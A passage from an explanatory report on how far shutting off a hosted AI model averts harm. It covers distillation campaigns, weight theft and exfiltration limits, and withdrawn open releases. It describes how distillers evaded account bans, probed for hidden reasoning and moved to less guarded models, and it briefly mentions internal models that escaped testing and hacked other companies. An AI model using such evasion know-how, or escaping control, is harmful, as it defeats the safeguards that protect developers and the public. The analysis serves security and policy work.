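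The four House members asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what would get the order lifted. A formal process would have produced this sort of information from the start. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The first criterion is close to 1 − s in the formula. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon finding would score very low on that criterion. But a company that grades its own jailbreaks has an interest in low scores, so it matters who does the scoring.

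Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to give this job to an independent agency. The agency would normally review new models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat in a model already on the market, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order, with written reasons due within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would have to patch and monitor the model. For moderate misuse, the developer would have to restrict who could use it. Only the most acute threats would lead to an emergency order.

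There are practical doubts about this plan. CAISI, on which Rasser would build the agency, has about 30 staff, and its leaders serve at the pleasure of the commerce secretary. Developers test their own models for months, so 72 hours sounds short, though Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had. A more awkward problem is that Fable 5 would probably have stayed online while the agency checked Amazon's report. That would have done no harm and avoided the shutdown if Anthropic was right about the bypass, but it would have given attackers up to three more days to use it if Sacks was right.

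## Copying a hosted model through its answers

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could no longer query the model, but they kept the answers they already had. A company with enough saved answers can train its own model on them, which is known as distillation. According to the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026), Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model.

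Distillation leaves the provider in full control of its own model, but it improves the other models that a cut-off user can turn to. In the formula for harm averted, it therefore mainly raises s, the share of stopped harm that resumes elsewhere.

### How distillation works

A distiller starts by choosing an ability it wants, such as programming, and writing prompts that exercise it. It sends these to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. If possible, it also saves the teacher's reasoning, which many models write out before they answer, because another model can learn from the intermediate steps. It then throws out bad examples and tidies the rest. Anthropic caught Z.ai using Claude for this tidying as well, with 770,609 exchanges in ten days. Finally, the distiller trains its own model (the student) to produce the teacher's answer to each prompt.

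The teacher can also score the answers of the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek used Claude for some of this scoring.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that copying a model through its answers is a looser form of distillation than the technique researchers named in 2015. In the original technique, the student model learned to match the probabilities the teacher model gave to possible outputs. Providers don't reveal enough about those probabilities through an API, so outsiders have to train the student on the finished text.

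Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities they never thought to ask about. A distiller gets only a sample of the model's behaviour, and needs a reasonably good model of its own to train on that sample, along with the chips to do it. The resulting student model has different weights and usually performs worse than the original. Closing the distiller's account prevents it from collecting more answers, but it keeps the answers it has already saved, and no longer needs them once the student is trained.

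### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three mainly targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as reasoning, programming and tool use.

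Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, and a single prompt often looked harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because near-identical prompts kept arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

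Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A provider that keeps improving its hosted model therefore gives distillers a better model to copy, unless it can keep them out.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect its models' answers and used disguised third-party routes to get round its restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Lawfare reported that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

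In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of taking 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it was attributing far more to Alibaba and had named seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
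| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran its own proxy service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | – | No count; bought other people's transcripts |

Some of the newer methods are harder to tell apart from ordinary use. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and sent back Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The prompts came from people doing real work, including an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi.

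Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In June the Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the claims against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry used distillation (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

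Many Western readers had little sympathy for Anthropic either. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who said it had trained its models on pirated books. That is a fair point about Anthropic's right to complain, but it doesn't affect what a student model can do. It matters more that outsiders can't check most of the attributions, which depend on account records and network data that Anthropic holds.

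### How much a student learns

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. The models mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples did not cover.

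More recent students learn more than style. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained four open-weight models with between 8 and 72 billion weights on about 5,000 harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then tested the students on eight hazardous chemistry tasks that Claude's safeguards are meant to block. Their measure was

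share of gap recovered = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If a student scored 20 before training and 40 afterwards, and an unrestricted teacher scored 70, the student would have recovered 20 of the 50 points, or 40% of the gap. The smallest student in the study recovered 25% and the best one 39%. Training on textbooks or on the student's own answers helped little or made things worse, so the gains came from the teacher's answers.

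With a newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus, the best student recovered 71% of the original gap, which the researchers still measured to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than to Opus. A better hosted model can therefore make an existing downloadable model more dangerous without anyone releasing new weights.

Another AI model graded the answers, and in a separate check it detected only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. One wrong detail can ruin a chemical procedure, so the scores may overstate how useful the student models would be in practice. But 5,000 examples is about 0.03% of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, so someone who wants one narrow ability could collect enough answers without standing out by volume.

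It is less clear how far such gains spread beyond the subject of the examples. Anthropic reports that in its own research a distilled model could help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that gains dropped steeply when the answers came from a more distant subject. In one comparison, answers in the closest subject recovered 34% of the gap, but answers in biology recovered only 17%. The two findings may be compatible, because the Chinese companies also collected reasoning, on a far larger scale, and general reasoning skill probably transfers more widely than facts about a subject. This is hard to settle because Anthropic published no scores.

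### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic says its safeguards "do not transfer" to a distilled model. This is true almost by definition for many of them, because filters, account bans and monitoring are separate from the original model and a distilled model can't learn them from its answers. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, went further and wrote that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately strip out security protocols, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A company may want a model without safeguards, but it doesn't have to strip out filters, because distillation doesn't copy them.

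A model's learned habits, such as refusing dangerous requests, could in principle carry over to a copy trained on its answers. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which student models picked up a modified teacher's hidden traits from training data unrelated to those traits. It also notes that evaluations of distilled models usually test whether the student kept the teacher's abilities, but not whether it kept the teacher's safety behaviour.

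The available measurements are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models. The distilled models produced stereotypes on 10.5% of neutral prompts, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models. But in one attack they leaked private information only 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. The distilled models also refused too many harmless requests in a test of moral judgement.

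Even if refusals carried over, they would give limited protection once someone released the student's weights. Kaunismaa and colleagues, for example, downloaded versions of their student models that other people had already altered to never refuse. A hosted student's safeguards depend on the company that runs it, which may have good ones.

### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' AI development. They infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence of how much the models gained. Part of their timeline also looks wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1.

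According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in the February figures would have a negligible effect on its next model. Interconnects considered the other two companies' exchanges more significant. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the two companies would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. That is small compared with the trillions of tokens of ordinary text that large models first learn from, but companies use distilled answers mainly in later stages of training, where datasets are much smaller. The team behind the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers, and Interconnects thought ten times as many would be reasonable.

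By the same arithmetic, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, so the February argument that the numbers were small looks weaker now. DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Token counts are still a crude measure, because companies used some exchanges for grading, cleaning data or everyday programming, and researchers have often found that answers from a strong teacher model make a student model worse.

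The sceptics' better argument is that another model's answers can't replace the attempts a model has to generate for itself in reinforcement learning, which take most of the computing power. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distilled data gives a model a very good start in reasoning but doubts that Chinese progress would slow much without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies that lack the data Xiaomi or ByteDance has. Chinese companies also may not need American models as teachers for much longer. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects more developers to use open-weight models as teachers, since these are now strong and may be easier to distill from.

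Nobody outside the companies can tell how much Chinese models have improved through distillation and how much through better data, chips and research. The sceptics are probably right that these models would keep improving without training on Claude's answers. If so, blocking distillation would slow the decline in the off switch's value but not stop it.

### Defences and their costs

*DistillGuard* (2026) observes that a single request from a distiller looks just like a normal one to the provider. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts and tries to link the accounts to one organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one. Even then, a ban may only interrupt a campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second.

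Identity checks make new accounts more expensive. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. The checks burden honest users whose accounts look suspicious, and they don't stop a company like SenseTime that buys saved conversations from intermediaries. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered these purchases much harder to stop than direct attacks.

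Providers can also hide the model's reasoning. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, and Claude now shows a summary. This keeps useful training material from distillers, but it also removes a way for honest customers to check how a model reached its answer, and some early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini's. Hiding the reasoning has not fully worked, either. One company tested more than 12,000 requests designed to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and although most failed, it built a larger campaign around those that worked. Anthropic responded by stopping new API customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which presumably affects some legitimate developers too.

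A more ambitious approach is to alter the answers so that a model trained on them learns less. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reviews several versions, including small changes to the hosted model's choice of words. It also covers watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the answers that let a provider detect such training afterwards but don't prevent it.

The American agencies recommend that providers subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also warn that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

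Dependable figures for how well altered answers work are hard to find. *DistillGuard* argues that providers have no principled way to weigh the damage to distillers against the damage to honest users. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that the result depends on what the tester assumes about the attacker, in particular how many requests the attacker can make, how many different prompts they have, and whether they can write the beginning of the model's answer. A defence that appears to work against an attacker who asks each question once may fail against one who can ask repeatedly.

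The clearest sign of a defence working in practice comes from Z.ai, which tried to distill Fable 5's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its researchers then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A provider can protect its own best model in this way, but the distiller can still learn from the next best model available.

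Strict filters can also block many harmless requests from honest users. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried their questions on a version of Claude with an experimental filter that had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. This version refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions. The researchers still collected about 4,000 answers on other harmless topics, and these were roughly as useful for training as answers from a model without the filter.

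Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use. This is some evidence in favor of structured access, but the company also failed to notice the forum group that used Mythos Preview for two weeks, so it may have missed distillation attempts too. Interconnects doubts that a leading company would stop selling API access to its best models, because so much of its business depends on those sales.

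### US government action

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios issued a White House memo accusing foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came shortly before Trump's planned trip to Beijing. According to ASIS International, the administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would frighten Chinese AI companies.

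The September advisory went further. It named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) and listed warning signs for American providers, such as new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, but it was still only advice to the providers being copied. That month China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models, Martindale reported.

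Just Security argues that better defences won't deter companies that gain a lot from distillation and lose almost nothing when a provider catches them. It proposes penalties that increase in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before exporting to them. The president would then authorise sanctions on the individuals involved and on the operators of the proxy services. If the campaigns continued, the government would block the companies' assets and ban all their dealings with Americans.

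The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic still caught the company distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. Sanctions on proxy operators might do more to prevent distillation, because several companies share the same networks, but a company can also set up its own proxy service behind a shell company, as MiniMax has done. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, for which the US has few alternative suppliers.

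## Stolen and leaked weights

In late February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama language model, rather than access to a hosted copy, to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. According to CyberScoop, the model was soon available through several file-sharing torrents. Meta's takedown requests could remove only particular copies, and others stayed in circulation.

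That June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risks and how it was updating its policies given the model's "unrestrained availability". Meta could no longer decide who had the model, though it could still set different rules for its next one.

In January 2024 a model of unknown origin called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan. In most early tests by users it matched or beat Mixtral, the best open model from the French company Mistral, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, The Decoder reported. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an old Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2. Mistral had quantised the leaked version, rounding its weights to save space, and it carried a watermark, VentureBeat reported. A watermark may help a company trace a leak, but it does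 not stop people from running the model.

Neither leak seems to have involved breaking into the developer's systems. Mistral had given its weights to a customer and Meta had given its weights to researchers, so each company relied on those recipients to keep the weights secure.

### Thefts that nobody has reported

No company appears to have publicly confirmed losing the weights of a leading closed model in 2025 or 2026. In the Mythos Preview incident of April 2026, which some headlines called a leak, a forum group had access to the hosted model but is not known to have taken the weights.

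Other cases involved trade secrets. In early 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A judge threw out part of the conviction in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*).

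The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none took place. Early in 2023, hackers got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of how the company's technology was designed. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of it only from press reports the next year. Many of the national security experts interviewed for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

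A model might also copy out its own weights. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models that escaped internal testing and hacked other companies, but there is no public sign that any of them copied out its weights. After those escapes, the Californian broadcaster KQED pointed out that no rule in force required developers to disclose such incidents to the public. A theft of weights could probably stay secret for the same reason.

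### What a thief gains and still lacks

Unlike a distiller, a thief gets the whole model, and the provider can neither switch off nor monitor the stolen copy. In the formula for harm averted, k is zero for everything the thief does with that copy. The provider could still shut down its own service, but that would cut off its customers without affecting the thief.

Stealing a model is much cheaper than training one. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 for a million words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought it might be possible to infer this from the weights.

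Computing power is a bigger obstacle for some thieves than for others. A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per weight. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need 13 of them just to hold the model. A state or a large company could easily get these, and a criminal group might rent them. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The need for chips makes theft for profit less attractive, but it does little to stop a thief who wants the model only for its own staff to use in hacking.

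The stolen copy also receives no updates. The thief can retrain it, but when the developer releases a better model, the thief has to steal again or fall behind. To build that model instead of stealing it, the thief would need the developer's engineering knowledge, which is not in the weights. A later RAND report warns that this knowledge is far harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The Ding and conference-room cases both concerned this kind of information, so a determined state might get the weights and the knowledge separately.

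### How long a transfer takes

The size of a leading model gives defenders an advantage, because a thief who copies it over a network needs time. With eight bits in a byte, the calculation is

seconds needed = number of weights × bytes per weight × 8 / bits per second

Copying a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, means transferring 8 trillion bits. This takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 9.3 days at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second.

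| Model | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights (as in Miqu), one byte each | 9 minutes | 16 hours |
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 trillion weights, two bytes each | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

A company can slow a theft down by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits in May 2025. Its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before being detected.

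Whether 9.3 days is long enough depends on how quickly the company notices. The forum group used Mythos Preview for two weeks before the story broke. That was a different kind of intrusion, but if a theft of weights went unnoticed for as long, a limit of 10 megabits per second would be too high. To make a 1-terabyte transfer last two weeks, the company would have to lower the limit to about 6.6 megabits per second.

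A software limit on outgoing data may fail if an intruder controls the software. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that caps the flow of data out, so that the cap holds even when nobody detects the attempted theft. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the protected area, and says that a company needs other controls if it is not.

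A popular model may well send out more data in a few days than its weights contain. Suppose a service has 100 million daily users who each receive 1,000 tokens of text (both figures are invented). At roughly four bytes per token, the service sends out 400 gigabytes a day and matches the size of a 1-terabyte model in two and a half days. Its ordinary answers would need an average of about 37 megabits per second, so limiting outgoing data to 10 megabits per second would cripple the service.

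One remedy is to compress the answers before they leave the protected area. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that ordinary language compresses extremely well, while weights generally do not. In the invented example, fourfold compression would reduce the flow to just over 9 megabits per second. The paper also suggests that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user. This would allow a much stricter limit on output from the model most worth stealing, but the user might get a worse answer.

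Companies can also check outgoing traffic for stolen weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a server that an intruder fully controls and whose outgoing traffic is supposed to consist of the model's answers. A defender can check this traffic because a model's normal output is largely predictable. The paper excludes other routes, such as a developer's laptop or physical theft of the machine, and a limit on network traffic does not cover those either. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that AI companies' researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

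Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought these limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different models, because a limit disrupts legitimate use much less for a model that a few hundred organisations use than for one that serves the public.

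### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to try to steal a model's weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each based on the most capable attacker it should probably stop. Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added defences |
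|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
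| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in the priority of the operations they are meant to stop. SL4 covers operations that states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the handful that matter most to the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

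The levels are rough guides based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, which fits the Miqu case. The customer's employee already had the weights, so better defences at Mistral's own offices would have made no difference.

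RAND's ranking of attackers may also be out of date. RAND treated having many zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, as something that set the strongest state attackers apart. But Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months in 2026. If criminals get similar tools, a company at SL3 may face attacks that RAND expected only from states. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, so it is hard to say which side gains more.

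### Where the companies stand

Outsiders know little about which level any leading company has reached. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk gave a personal estimate but warned that this is "not publicly stated anywhere".

Anthropic has at least described its aims for protecting weights. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, with more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. The protections were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly the aim of RAND's SL3. Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It also limited outgoing traffic, which resembles an SL4 measure, but RAND wanted hardware to enforce such limits, and Anthropic called its own version preliminary.

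Anthropic rewrote the policy behind these commitments in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, arguing that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development if it could not implement required protections in time, but GovAI says it did not lower its existing protections. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a separate section of industry recommendations.

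Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the reference to SL4 and the advice that companies should guard against insiders, including the chief executive. But he objected that if safety requires SL4 across the industry, anything less at Anthropic is insufficient by the company's own reasoning. Anthropic's answer about competitors explains why it will not make a binding commitment on its own, but it does not make the weights any safer. The company more or less concedes this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists security among the areas it must "quickly and dramatically" improve.

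This leaves a gap where a theft would be hardest to detect. If Anthropic's protections work as intended, they should stop most criminals, but the company has not claimed they would stop a capable state that made stealing the company's weights a priority.

### Secret theft and public leaks

When a state secretly steals a model, one more capable actor has a copy. The state has good reasons not to share it, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give its rivals the same abilities. The developer can still cut off everyone else. But after a public leak, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, much as after a deliberate release.

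Suppose one state accounts for a tenth of the harmful use of a hosted model (an invented share). If it steals the weights, k falls from 1 to 0.9. With d at 0.6, r at 0.5 and s at 0.2, as in the first invented case, the share of harm averted falls only from 0.24 to about 0.22. After a public leak, k could fall much further, and s would rise towards 1.

The formula may understate the harm from the secret theft because it treats all harmful use alike. A state can combine the model with skilled hackers, weapons laboratories and plenty of chips, so its tenth of the use might do most of the damage. The developer may also never discover the theft, in which case it would go on believing that it could switch off every copy, and nobody would warn the people the state was attacking. After a public leak, defenders at least know what they are facing and can start fixing the weaknesses that the model is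 good at finding.

The cost of hardware at first limits who can run the largest models after a public leak. Most individuals can't afford to run a model that needs 13 expensive chips, but people can reduce the hardware needed by quantising the model, as Mistral had done with Miqu, or by using it to train a smaller one.

A model stolen in secret can later leak to the public. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, and the material leaked from the CIA included hacking tools. A state that steals a model has to protect its copy from its own insiders, and the original developer cannot control how well it does so.

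## Open releases and attempts to recall them

A developer that publishes its model's weights can later take down its own download page, but it can't remove the copies other people have made. Meta was in the same position after the Llama leak. Some developers have still tried to withdraw models after releasing them.

### Three withdrawals

In April 2024 a China-based team at Microsoft Research Asia published the language model WizardLM-2, and Microsoft took it down within hours. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. According to a news report quoted by Slashdot, company policy required an internal safety board to approve every model before publication, and the team had "accidentally missed" the testing.

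OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had also just started hosting WizardLM-2. It kept the model available, labelled it experimental, and published its own toxicity results. WizardLM-2 was a retrained version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, so even if every copy had been recalled, the model that Microsoft's team started from would still have been available to everyone.

In August 2024, the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page without a public explanation. The model had been public for nearly two years. Programs that fetched it from that address stopped working, but users soon put up a mirror under another name, and many people already had the file on their own computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open image models have become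 the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Removing the original page gives people who use a model for that no reason to delete their copies.

In late 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where people could try it without installing anything, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation about her. Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from the public. Developers could still use Gemma through an API, and the weights stayed available for download.

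The Gemma withdrawal probably suited its purpose best. People who might mistake a chatbot's made-up claims for fact are unlikely to install the model at home, so closing the website removed most of the risk that they would be misled. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that taking down a page can also make a model much less accessible to casual users. But it does little to stop someone who wants to use the model to do harm, because they need only one surviving copy. OpenAI was able to restore the old GPT-4o within days in April 2025, but it can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

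### Measuring catch-up time

Since recalls don't work against determined users, the off switch on a hosted model loses much of its value once somebody publishes an equivalent open model. The catch-up time is the time between the two releases. Estimates of it for 2026 range from about two months to eight, mostly because people measure it in different ways.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. In a May 2026 update, it estimated that the average lag since January was four months. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

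For the update, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the period and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is lenient because a model that is probably still somewhat worse can pass it. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag rose from four months to six.

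CAISI, the US government's AI testing unit, found a longer lag. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was some eight months older. CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It converts ability to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

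On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used tasks that were not public. A developer can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and the model's scores then overstate how well it handles new problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that its own estimate may therefore be too short. Private tests are probably the better guide to what a misuser could do with a model.

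*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed.

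A lag measured on release day will therefore be shorter than an average over every day. If a company published an open model every four months, each two months behind at launch, the lag would grow from two months to six before the next release and average four. This difference in method may explain some of the gap between Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four months.

The lag is short largely because of Chinese companies. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model by Raschka's measure, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, open models could take several months longer to catch up.

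All of these methods compare public models. They can understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because a closed developer may have reached the same level earlier in private. This matters less for an off switch, which is useful only once people are using the model.

### Whether hacking ability follows the average

The lag in a particular dangerous ability can be longer or shorter than a general index shows. Hacking is the best-measured ability.

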